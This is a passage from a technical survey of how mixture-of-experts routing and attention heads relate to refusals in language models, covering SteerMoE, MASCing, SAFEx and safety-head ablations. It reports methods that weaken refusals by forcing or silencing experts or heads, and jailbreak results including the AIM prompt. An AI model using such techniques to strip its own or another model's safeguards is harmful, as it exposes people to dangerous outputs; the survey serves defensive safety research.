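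Ye and colleagues found that the colon followed visibly different paths through Qwen3-30B-A3B depending on whether it marked a type in Python code, introduced a list, or separated hours from minutes. In GPT-OSS-20B, tokens with the same path through layers 8 to 16 often shared a meaning across languages. One group contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and the Chinese term for blood lipids. This fits their finding that language, exact token and position in the text are encoded mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers.

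They then clustered tokens by the visible part, the blind part or the whole vector, and grouped tokens that stayed together across the same nine layers. An automated rater found at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases, but the visible part gave more varied groups. Ten tokens sampled from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.4 for the whole vector and 1.1 for the blind part, whose groups were mostly the same word repeated.

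*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) independently supports this, reporting paths that specialised in punctuation, people's names and verbs of speech. Any dataset could cover only a tiny fraction of the models' roughly 10²⁹ possible paths, so it means little that tokens used few of them. A stronger result came from restricting a model to the 500 paths most common early in its training and then training it further, which did not reduce its accuracy (48.9% on average, against 48.7% without the restriction). However, this model's routers shared weights across layers, which already concentrates tokens on fewer paths.

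Ye and colleagues call paths "monosemantic", which is still too strong. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) measured agreement between tokens. Religion-related tokens scored 0.47 for sharing an expert at each layer, compared with 0.19 for generic tokens, so the tendency is clear but has many exceptions. Wang and colleagues are more sceptical. They found that solutions two different models wrote to the same maths question shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different questions. In its late layers, GPT-OSS-20B used almost the same experts to read an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon, and its expert use diverged only once it began to write. Wang and colleagues measured how often each expert ran, not the order of experts for each token, so their results don't refute the findings about paths. But the results make it risky to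 judge a request by its routing before the model has started answering.

The case against single experts is also open to dispute. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) automatically generated descriptions of individual experts, and they argue that experts behave as causally coherent units.

### Consequences for safety

Suppose the next layer's router has the rows (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and that the first layer adds nothing to the stream. The state (2, 1, 5) scores 5 and 2, so the first expert runs. Changing the third number to 1 would not affect the earlier router's choice, but it would change this router's scores to 1 and 2, so the second expert would run instead. An edit that cannot affect routing in one layer can therefore change it in the next. In a real model, the selected experts also process the edited vector, and attention copies parts of it to other tokens.

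A defence that monitors routing can therefore miss an attacker's change entirely at the layer where it enters. The change may show up at later routers, but by then it has already passed through an expert.

Ye and colleagues leave open whether the separation holds in a model's behaviour. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, tested part of this question by removing the part of a steering direction visible to the router before adding the rest. The edit can still disturb later routers, so preserving routing through the whole model takes repeated correction and a second run. They first run the model without steering and record the visible part of each router's input, then restore those parts during the steered run. On Mixtral, ordinary steering moved the router scores further from their original values in deeper layers, with the cosine distance rising from 0.038 in layer 17 to 0.119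 in layer 27. When the visible parts were restored, the distance stayed at or below 0.004 in all of the last 16 layers.

The behavioural results were mixed. Steering towards truth with this protection raised the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model preferred the true answer from 41.0% to 58.6%, averaged over six models. Using the method to replace single facts succeeded 96.3% of the time, but the model's preference for the correct answer about a neighbouring fact fell from 85.0% to 22.9%, so keeping the same experts did not keep the edit specific. Only one comparison held the steering direction fixed, and it measured how much steering weakened refusals. The protection made that steering much stronger, so it could help an attacker who has the weights as much as a defender.

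Zhang and colleagues also measured what routing responds to. They fed three models the same harmful requests, followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and compared the routing on a scale where 0 means identical. Routing differed by 0.005 to 0.043 between refusing and complying with the same request, and by 0.031 to 0.349 between refusals of two different requests. It differed by 0.10 between harmful requests and harmless rewrites on the same topic, and by about 0.23 between randomly paired requests. Routing seems to depend more on the subject of a request than on its intent or the model's decision about it. A monitor that reads only routing might detect that a conversation is about hacking but be poor at distinguishing an attack from a defence.

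The visible part of the vector carries content as well as a routing signal, so changing it to switch experts may harm content, though Ye and colleagues suggest it might not. Experts receive the whole vector, and Ahrac and colleagues show that they use the visible part. During training, a router's row for an expert and that expert's own input weights are both updated along the vectors of the tokens sent there, so they tend to become sensitive to similar directions. In OLMoE, with the selected experts and their weights held fixed, removing the router's direction from the experts' input raised the model's prediction error in 15 of 16 layers. The increase was 1.6 to 54 times the median for 32 control directions.

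Fayyaz and colleagues change routing more cleanly by altering the router's scores and leaving the vector alone. Athmaram and colleagues forced whole paths this way and found that forcing format paths changed the text, while forcing topic paths hardly changed it.

### What carries over to dense models

Dense models have no router, but each attention head can be split in a similar way. A head's scores depend on the residual stream only through the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, and *SVD-Attention* (2026) notes that the rank of this matrix cannot exceed the head's internal width. With 32 heads and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, that width is typically 128. About 97% of the dimensions at the current token then have no effect on where the head attends. The same is true at earlier tokens, but for a different set of dimensions.

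The guarantee is weaker for a whole layer. Each of the 32 heads can read a different 128-dimensional subspace, and together these subspaces may cover the entire stream, so an edit that does not affect one head's routing may change another's.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used the decomposition to trace which signals make a head attend to a particular token. Most of the signals lay along a single axis. An automated procedure found a short description that fitted better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. In a four-language test, the models reused the same heads across languages, but the signals that directed those heads were often specific to one language. A defence that detects such a signal in English might therefore miss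 a translated request.

Attention also has no cut-off like a router's margin, below which no change affects which experts are selected. A head's attention weights vary continuously with its scores, so even a slight change in the differences between those scores alters how much the head reads from each token.

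## Switching experts on and off

A router does have such a cut-off, which gives an intervention a definite target. SteerMoE, which Fayyaz and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses this cut-off to switch experts on or off while the model runs. It needs no training or changes to the weights, only a count of how often the model uses each expert on different texts.

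### Choosing experts by counting

To find experts linked to safety, Fayyaz and colleagues took harmful questions from BeaverTails, a dataset with labelled answers, and paired each question with two replies. One was a stock refusal and the other was the harmful answer from the dataset. They fed both texts to the model instead of letting it write its own, because a safety-trained model rarely writes the harmful version. For every expert they then computed the share of reply tokens that the router sent to it, and took the difference:

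$$\Delta_{\ell,i} = p^{(1)}_{\ell,i} - p^{(2)}_{\ell,i}$$

Here $p^{(1)}_{\ell,i}$ is the share of refusal tokens that expert $i$ in layer $\ell$ processes, and $p^{(2)}_{\ell,i}$ is the share of tokens in harmful answers that it processes. An expert that processes 30% of the refusal tokens and 10% of the tokens in harmful answers has a score of 0.2.

Experts can be ranked by the difference or the ratio between how often they run on two kinds of text. The ratio favours rare experts. An expert that runs 50 times on refusals and once on harmful answers has a huge ratio, which may mean nothing. In a test of faithfulness (answering from a supplied document even where it contradicts what the model remembers), Qwen3-30B-A3B initially scored 81%. Switching off the 500 experts ranked highest by difference raised the score to 97%, while switching off the 500 ranked highest by a log-odds ratio raised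 it to 82%.

The faithfulness pairs were reading-comprehension questions with and without the passage, and Fayyaz and colleagues counted only the question's tokens. This comparison is cleaner than the one for safety because the counted words are identical within each pair. In the safety pairs they differ, so an expert can score highly just by processing the vocabulary of refusals. The single token "Sorry" activates 45 of Qwen3's 50 top safety experts. Those experts may affect whether the model refuses, or only how it phrases a refusal.

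### The steering rule

SteerMoE first turns the router's scores into log-probabilities, $s_i = \log p_i$, so that layers with different score ranges become comparable. It then overwrites the scores of the chosen experts:

$$\text{activate: } s_e \leftarrow \max_j s_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{deactivate: } s_e \leftarrow \min_j s_j - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ is small, for example 0.01. The router then selects and weights the top $k$ experts as usual.

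If a layer runs two of its four experts, and the experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their log-probabilities are −0.44, −1.44, −2.44 and −3.44. Activating the fourth expert raises its log-probability to −0.43.

| Change | Experts that run | Shares of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | First and second | 73% and 27% |
| Activate the fourth | Fourth and first | 50.2% and 49.8% |
| Deactivate the first | Second and third | 73% and 27% |
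| Deactivate the fourth | First and second | 73% and 27% |

The fourth expert goes from contributing nothing to supplying half the layer's output, and the second drops out. Almost all of the effect comes from moving the expert three units up to the top of the list. Making the margin ten times larger would only raise its share to 52.5%. This is a large intervention, although Fayyaz and colleagues call it minimal and it is milder than giving the chosen expert all the weight.

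An activated expert always makes up at least $1/k$ of the routed experts' total contribution. This minimum is half in Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE, a quarter in the GPT-OSS models and an eighth in Qwen3 and OLMoE. It applies at every token, including the many that have nothing to do with safety.

Deactivating experts disrupts a model less than activating them, because switching off an expert that would not have run anyway changes nothing, as the last row shows. In Qwen3, activating experts damaged fluency at much lower numbers than deactivating them did, so Fayyaz and colleagues recommend deactivation. To steer models towards safety, however, they only activated experts: 5 in four of the models, 15 in Qwen3 and 20 in Mixtral. To steer towards faithfulness, they mainly deactivated experts, up to 500 of Qwen3's 6,144.

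### Results on six models

The safety tests covered six models and four sets of harmful requests. One set consisted of requests wrapped in AIM, an old jailbreak prompt with instructions to play an amoral character. A separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labeled each reply safe or unsafe.

In 18 of the 24 combinations of model and test set, the unsteered model already gave safe replies at least 97% of the time, so steering had almost nothing to improve. These are the other six:

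| Model and test set | Safe replies, unsteered | Steered towards safety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIM jailbreak | 7% | 27% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, AIM jailbreak | 93% | 97% |
| Mixtral, AIM jailbreak | 12% | 17% |
| Mixtral, TDC2023 | 74% | 77% |
| Mixtral, MaliciousInstruct | 66% | 80% |
| Mixtral, AdvBench | 82% | 86% |

The headline gain of 20 points comes from the first row, where nearly three quarters of the replies remained unsafe. On the three sets without a jailbreak prompt, steering in the opposite direction lowered safety by as much as 41 points, from 66% to 25% for Mixtral on MaliciousInstruct. With the AIM prompt, safety fell further, by up to 100 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Ceiling effects probably explain part of the asymmetry between gains and losses, since a model already at 100% cannot improve.

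Fayyaz and colleagues checked for over-refusal with 100 harmless instructions containing misleading verbs, such as "How to capture precious moments?". Every model answered all of them in every condition, but they were too easy to reveal a modest rise in refusals. Fluency under safety steering was 99% or 100%, though this score covers grammar and word choice, not whether the answer is correct.

The faithfulness gains were broader. Accuracy rose in 25 of the 30 combinations of five benchmarks and six models, and the average gain over all 30 was about 7 points. The largest gain was Mixtral's on MQuAKE, which asks about sentences that contradict known facts. Its accuracy there rose 27 points, from 47% to 74%. But the same steering reduced Mixtral's accuracy at recognising that a passage did not contain the answer from 49% to 28%, and its score on the reading-comprehension control fell from 95%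 to 88%. The steering had switched off 100 of Mixtral's 256 experts, which may explain these losses.

### SteerMoE in other researchers' tests

Fayyaz and colleagues tested SteerMoE against one jailbreak, which most of the models already resisted, so their results show little about how well it defends against jailbreaks. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it against three stronger jailbreak methods. On OLMoE, the share of harmless replies rose from 47% to 50%, from 10% to 13% and from 24% to 27%. On Qwen3, it rose from 4% to 7%, from 4% to 8% and from 9% to 11%.

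With 100 test requests, each gain amounts to two to four replies. All six are in the same direction, so the effect may be real, but it is far too small for a defence. Over-refusal and general abilities barely changed, as expected from an intervention with so little effect.

The retest may not have used SteerMoE's best setting. Liang and colleagues describe SteerMoE as suppressing unsafe experts, whereas the original safety runs activated safe ones. They also tested it as a baseline for their own method, which retrains experts. However, two other groups found similar results.

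*MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SteerMoE raised the average defence rate across seven models from 52.5% to 58.4% in conversations that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. On GPT-OSS-20B, SteerMoE slightly lowered the rate.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, worked with Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, two models that take images as well as text. They added a fixed amount to the chosen experts' scores instead of lifting them to the top. On their main benchmark, the average attack success rate went from 41.3% to 40.4% for Qwen3-VL and stayed at 84% for Kimi-VL. Stronger steering lowered Qwen3-VL's attack success rate on two other test sets, from 57% to 42.5% and from 23% to 16%.

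### Learning a mask over experts

SteerMoE counts how often an expert ran but doesn't record where in the text, and it ignores experts that narrowly missed selection. MASCing, by te Lintelo and colleagues, uses both kinds of information. It records the router's raw scores for every token and layer, then trains a small recurrent network, an LSTM, to read them in order and predict how the model will behave. For the defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, the LSTM learned to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from conversations in which the model eventually gave a harmful reply.

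They then freeze the LSTM and use it as a stand-in for the model. Every expert in every layer gets an adjustable number that they add to its router score, and gradient descent searches for numbers that make the LSTM predict safe behaviour. A penalty pushes most of the numbers towards zero, and te Lintelo and colleagues discard the smallest. The remaining numbers form the mask $\hat S$. At run time the scores $g$ for token $t$ in layer $\ell$ become

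$$g'_{t,\ell} = g_{t,\ell} + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell\,\hat S_\ell$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is the usual spread of that layer's scores and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The mask applies only to the tokens of the prompt, and the router handles the reply unaided.

Because the mask shifts scores instead of overwriting them, its effect depends on the token. Suppose it adds 1.5 to the third expert's score in the earlier example. On a token with original scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the third expert overtakes the second and supplies 38% of the output. On a token with original scores of 4, 3, 0 and −1, the same shift doesn't change which experts are selected. SteerMoE would force the third expert to be selected for both tokens and give it half the output.

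The test conversations and the conversations used to build the mask came from different datasets. A defence succeeded only if every reply was safe and coherent.

| Model | Unsteered | SteerMoE | MASCing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 52.8% | 59.6% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.0% | 61.2% | 88.0% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 48.8% | 51.2% | 80.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47.6% | 66.8% | 77.2% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.6% | 59.2% | 80.8% |
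| Qwen1.5-MoE | 51.6% | 58.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.2% | 52.8% | 89.2% |
| Average | 52.5% | 58.4% | 83.9% |

The method also works for other behaviours. A second mask raised the share of neutral answers to political questions from 31.8% to 75.4% on four models. A third raised compliance with requests for adult content from 52.6% to 82.0% on four models. Whether the technique makes a model safer therefore depends on what the operator trains the mask to do.

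The defensive mask lowered accuracy on three general benchmarks by 3.8 points on average, and by 5.3 points for Mixtral. It also raised refusals of harmless questions by 3.3 points on average. Those were general reasoning questions that don't sound dangerous, so over-refusal could be higher for harmless requests that do.

te Lintelo and colleagues also tested an adaptive adversary. They had GPT-4.1 run the attack, told it that the target used a fixed mask on its router scores, and let it rephrase its messages in response to refusals. It made five attempts at each of 100 harmful goals. Three models withstood all five attempts on 30.7% of the goals without the mask and on 74.3% with it. On the ordinary test conversations the same three models averaged 86.0%, so adapting helped the attacker but did not undo the defence. This attacker could only send prompts and never saw the mask.

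The mask's effect depends on which experts it changes. When te Lintelo and colleagues moved the same numbers to other experts in the same layers, the defence rate on Qwen3 fell to 45.7%, slightly below that of the unsteered model. Token order also matters, and a classifier that predicts behaviour well can still produce a weak mask. An LSTM that read the tokens in random order predicted Qwen3's behaviour with 89.1% accuracy, compared with 94.5% when it read them in order, but its mask reached a defence rate of only 57.7%. A linear classifier was 84.7% accurate, and its mask had almost no effect.

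Another experiment forced experts on instead of shifting their scores, and the average defence rate dropped from 83.9% to 69.0%. This probably overstates the advantage of shifting scores, because the forced version used infinite scores, which is harsher than SteerMoE's actual rule, and relied on an LSTM that received only which experts ran. The forced version still outperformed SteerMoE's 58.4%, which suggests that learning which experts to change helps on its own.

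The steering strength needs careful tuning. On the data used to choose the settings, Phi-3.5-MoE's defence rate fell from 57.7% without steering to 20.1% at $\alpha = 1.5$. Qwen3 was still improving at 1.75 but collapsed at 2. An operator who changes the model or its system prompt would have to recheck the setting.

### Experts that detect harm and experts that refuse

SteerMoE and MASCing treat safety as one behaviour. Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) had earlier divided it in two, arguing in *SAFEx* that some experts recognise harmful content and others produce the refusal. This division among experts parallels the separate harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues reported in the activations.

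They define the groups by comparing the experts that a model uses most often on plain harmful requests with those it uses most often on jailbreak versions of the same requests:

$$E_{\text{detect}} = E_{\text{plain}} \cap E_{\text{jailbreak}}, \qquad E_{\text{refuse}} = E_{\text{plain}} \setminus E_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

Lai and colleagues reason that the model recognises harm in both cases but usually refuses only the plain version. They repeat the count on several random subsets and keep only the experts that rank near the top every time, which reduces the influence of any one sample.

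Silencing the refusal group of 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 93.6% to 71.6%. In three other models, silencing two to five experts lowered the rate by 20 to 22 percentage points. That is a large effect for so few experts, but Qwen3 still refused most of the requests, so the silenced experts cannot be the only source of its refusals. The jailbreak prompts had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 45.2%.

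The result also depends on how researchers pick the experts. When Lai and colleagues skipped the repeated sampling, they got 15 experts in Qwen3, and silencing them lowered refusals by only 7 points.

The evidence for the detection group is weaker. Its definition doesn't use harmless requests, so an expert that is active on almost any text would qualify. Lai and colleagues report that the models used similar experts on harmless and plain harmful requests. They also trained linear probes on the experts' outputs, and the detection group separated harmful from harmless requests better than randomly chosen experts did. This shows that the outputs contain information about harm, but not that the experts detect it, because they receive the whole residual stream and may just pass on what earlier layers computed. A more direct test would be to silence the group and measure whether later layers still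 represent the request as harmful.

The refusal group has a similar problem. A jailbreak changes the wording, length and style of a request as well as the model's decision, and any of these can change which experts run.

### Forced routing and natural routing

Forcing an expert on shows how the model behaves with a mixture of experts that its router did not choose. If safety improves, that mixture is enough to improve it, but this doesn't show that the model normally refuses by selecting that expert.

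Forcing an expert off is more informative about how the model normally works. If refusals become rarer, the expert was contributing something that the others could not fully replace. An unchanged refusal rate is less informative. As Fayyaz and colleagues point out, training spreads work across experts, so similar ones can often take over.

The choice of experts matters in these experiments. On GPT-OSS-120B, changing 100 random experts left the safe-response rate at 100% in all three runs, while changing the 100 highest-scoring experts in the unsafe direction lowered it, so general damage to routing does not explain the drop.

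Natural routing, however, changes little when a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues found this with harmful requests, and again when they compared ordinary coding and translation requests with versions designed to make the model refuse. Routing differed between the two versions by 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation (0 means identical routing), far less than it differed between coding and translation. These averages can hide a large change in a few experts, so they don't contradict SteerMoE. But they suggest that a model can refuse or comply using mostly the same experts, with the difference in the content those experts process.

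Routing and activation statistics have also been a poor guide to what experts do. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) audited four common statistics that developers use to decide which experts a model can do without, and found that they often failed to predict the effect of removing an expert. That work concerned compression rather than safety. For refusals, Marbut and colleagues found that routing statistics did not reliably identify the experts whose outputs give effective steering directions.

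Router scores may be more useful for detecting harmful prompts than for steering the model. Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the scores at the last token of the prompt and had the system refuse whenever the estimated probability of harm was at least 40%. The overall error rate fell from 33.6% to 4.4% on Qwen3-VL and from 67.8% to 5.4% on Kimi-VL, but false refusals rose from 3% to 5.5% on Qwen3-VL and from 3% to 12% on Kimi-VL. The classifier's weights had almost no correlation with the scores used to choose experts for steering, and the chosen experts accounted for only a small part of the classifier's total weight. The information about harm was spread over many experts, so changing a few of them could not have had the same effect.

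The classifier did better than one would expect if routing reflected only the topic. On Qwen3-VL it missed only 2% of the requests in which the picture and the text were harmless separately but harmful together. But it depended heavily on its training examples. When Yang and colleagues left out those that paired a harmful picture with harmless text, the attack success rate for requests of that kind rose from 14.5% to 83.4%. A classifier that read the final layer's activations instead had an error rate of 5.3%, so the information was not unique to the router.

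## Removing and swapping attention heads

Dense models have no experts to switch off, so researchers looking for the source of a refusal have mostly silenced attention heads instead. Their results conflict. In some experiments, one head out of about a thousand seems to determine whether a model refuses, while in others, silencing twenty heads makes almost no difference.

### Finding safety heads by deleting them

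Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, silenced heads one at a time and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed on a harmful request $q$:

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = \mathrm{KL}\left(p(q),\; p_{-h}(q)\right)$$

Here $p$ comes from the intact model and $p_{-h}$ from the model without head $h$. A high score shows that the prediction changed, but not whether it moved towards compliance. Zhou and colleagues argue that if a model almost always refuses, a change is probably towards compliance, and they checked this by letting the model write full answers. Silencing the top-scoring head for each request raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 27% to 55% on Vicuna-7B.

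Their second method, Sahara, looks for heads that matter across a set of harmful requests. It records the last layer's activations for all the requests, finds the main axes along which they vary, and measures how far those axes rotate when a head is removed. It starts with the head whose removal rotates them most, then repeatedly adds the head that increases the rotation most. Removing three heads, which hold 0.018% of Llama-2's parameters, raised the attack success rate to 72%. Removing more than about three lowered the rate again because the model began to write nonsense, which counts as a failed attack.

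Zhou and colleagues silenced heads in two ways. One shrinks the matrices behind the attention scores until all the scores are equal, so the head reads an even average of everything before the current token. The other leaves the attention pattern alone and shrinks what the head writes to almost nothing. Averaged over groups of one to five heads that Sahara found in Llama-2, the attack success rate rose by:

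| Method | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Even out where the head reads | 68 points | 63 points |
| Shrink what the head writes | 2 points | 0 points |

Ordinary ablation can't separate these two halves of a head. A head with even attention still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average over the whole prompt, which may lead later layers to process the prompt as harmless. The rest of the model mostly works without the head's output. The two methods' top ten heads also overlapped little, so the choice of heads may explain some of the gap. When Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each request, shrinking the output had a larger effect, 22 and 30 points on average.

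### Ranking heads by the refusal direction

A cheaper way to find heads starts from represented content. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, took the refusal direction $r$ of Arditi and colleagues and scored each head by how much its output $o_h$ at the last token lies along it:

$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

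Researchers silenced the highest-scoring heads for each of 50 harmful requests, in four models with 784 or 1,024 heads each. Silencing a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. For example, with 50 heads silenced, Llama-3-8B gave a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused.

With around 200 heads silenced, the outputs became very short or incoherent. Qwen-7B answered 4% of requests by saying it wasn't sure what the user meant when 100 heads were silenced, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A judge that only checks for harmful text would count these replies as safe.

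The score ignores the sign of the projection. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier two-dimensional example, a head that writes (1, 2) and one that writes (−1, −2) both score 2.2, although the first promotes refusal and the second opposes it. Silencing the top-ranked heads can therefore remove both kinds. The method is also somewhat circular, because removing the heads that write most along a direction is bound to weaken the signal along it. But the choice of heads still matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) ranks heads by a direction specific to refusals for lack of knowledge, and the effect was concentrated in the heads that this ranking selected.

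Huang and colleagues found critical heads mainly in the middle and upper layers, whereas Sahara found them mostly in the early layers. The two sets of heads may be different parts of one process. Evening out attention disrupts heads that read the request, which have to act early, while the refusal direction identifies heads that write the result.

Huang and colleagues also compared plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions in Llama-2. The eight highest-scoring heads contributed less in total under every jailbreak, though the weakened heads varied by attack and one attack strengthened a head. They conclude that attacks exploit the small number of safety heads, and they propose spreading safety over more heads by dropping random ones during training. The measurement alone doesn't establish the cause, because the heads' outputs contribute to the refusal direction, and a jailbreak that weakens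 that direction by any route will also lower these scores.

### Heads that suppress refusal

Some heads reduce refusal, so silencing them can make a model safer. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers trained a linear probe to estimate from the activations how likely a model was to refuse. In poorly aligned models, this estimate rose during the reasoning, stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed markers that close the reasoning.

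To find the cause of the drop, Yin and colleagues passed each head's output at that point through the probe separately, this time keeping the sign. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. Silencing 3% of the heads, chosen by these scores, brought the attack success rate below 10%. Before any intervention, the two distilled DeepSeek models that they later fine-tuned had rates of 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench.

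The probe was trained to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary chats, so its score may partly track whether the model detects harm. The score also measures only a head's direct contribution, not its influence through later layers. The ablation is better evidence than the probe because the models gave fewer harmful answers after it.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) supports this result. Silencing selected heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks and mostly preserved behaviour on harmless requests. Scaling the same heads' outputs to between half and twice their normal size had weak and inconsistent effects, so an operator can't assume that halving the outputs would give half the protection of silencing the heads.

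Yin and colleagues don't recommend ablation as a defence, because a head usually has several functions, later components may compensate for its loss, and existing software for running models doesn't support the change. They instead fine-tuned the models on the 700 training examples, out of about 40,000, with the largest drops. This lowered the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in the other, and reduced each model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by at most one point.

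### Why silencing heads can do nothing

By contrast, in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) found that silencing up to 20 heads that attend strongly to the system prompt changed at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals. However, where those heads attended still mattered.

One possible reason is that these were the wrong heads. A head may read the system prompt to find out which language or tone to use. Another is that twenty heads, around 2% of such a model, are too few. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, provides a useful comparison of the two. Frank silenced several groups of heads in Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and human annotators who didn't know the condition labelled the answers:

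| Heads silenced | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| One, the suspected trigger | 32 |
| Five in the trigger's layer | 30 |
| Seven in a later layer | 30 |
| Ten top-ranked heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 across several layers | 14 |

Removing ten heads across several layers had a much larger effect than removing seven in one layer, and removing 26 less carefully chosen heads did no better than removing ten. So the choice of heads and their spread across layers matter more than the number removed. These data can't separate selection from spread, because the ten heads differ from the smaller groups in both. The result didn't hold in Gemma-2-2B, where silencing all the candidate groups together only reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29.

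Attention may also matter less to safety than the search for safety heads implies. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that copied parts of a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training. Copying the feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of harmful requests as copying the attention weights. Zhou and colleagues had done the reverse, putting the attention weights from before safety training into the aligned model, which stayed almost as safe as before. Both results suggest that safety training mainly changes feed-forward layers, which then use existing attention heads. The relative importance of attention and feed-forward layers may also vary between models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), on how post-training methods shape refusal, allows for circuits in which feed-forward blocks are the main causal components.

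### Self-repair

A model can also compensate for a missing head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount by which its output, with no help from later layers, raises the score of the correct next token. If nothing compensates, removing the head should lower that score by the same amount. Self-repair is the difference:

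$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In their example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, so the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Some of this self-repair comes solely from the model rescaling the final vector to a standard size before the unembedding. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. Another part comes from small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

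Self-repair was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it restored almost none of the lost effect on some tokens and more than all of it on others. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one can. In their account nothing switches on after an ablation. Some components oppose the removed one all the time, and deleting it just releases them. They tested this with true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal in these neurons from normal ($\lambda = 1$) through absent ($\lambda = 0$) to reversed ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution of each later unit $r$:

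$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is absent. Researchers running an ablation study would record a gain of two and call it a repair, although the unit followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights, with a negative slope. The straight line also predicted the results at intermediate signal strengths that they had left out when fitting it. They picked the units for their link to words about truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the models.

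If refusal works the same way, silencing a safety head also removes the opposition to it, so the measured effect will often understate what the head does. That could explain some of the failures to find an effect. But these experiments tested next-token prediction and factual judgements, and compensation was not enough to protect Phi-4-mini's refusals when Frank removed ten heads. There is more direct evidence that the choice of heads explains the conflict.

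### Activation swaps

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by replacing a head's output instead of deleting it. Frank used pairs of matched prompts, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall. To swap an activation, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt but gives a single head the activation it had on the other. The head's output keeps a normal size and form, and only the part that depends on the difference between the prompts changes. Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting a head to zero removes an amount of signal that varies from prompt to prompt.

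Let $L_s$ and $L_c$ be the model's average surprise per token (its negative log-probability) at a normal answer to the control question, when that answer follows the sensitive prompt $s$ or the control prompt $c$. A model that wants to refuse finds the answer more surprising after $s$. In outline, the two tests for a head $h$ are:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{L_s - L_{s,\,h \leftarrow c}}{L_s - L_c}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{L_{c,\,h \leftarrow s} - L_c}{L_s - L_c}$$

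The arrow shows which prompt the head's activation comes from. Suppose $L_s$ is 3.0 and $L_c$ is 1.0, a gap of 2.0. If giving the head its control activation during the sensitive prompt lowers $L_s$ to 2.9, the head's necessity is 5% of the gap. If giving it the sensitive activation during the control prompt raises $L_c$ to 1.04, its sufficiency is 2%. A head with both necessity and sufficiency is a candidate trigger. A head with necessity but little sufficiency probably strengthens a signal that started elsewhere.

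Swapping attention heads, like ablating them, can locate a routing component, but it can't show whether the routing depends on where the head attended or on what it copied.

### The gate and its amplifiers

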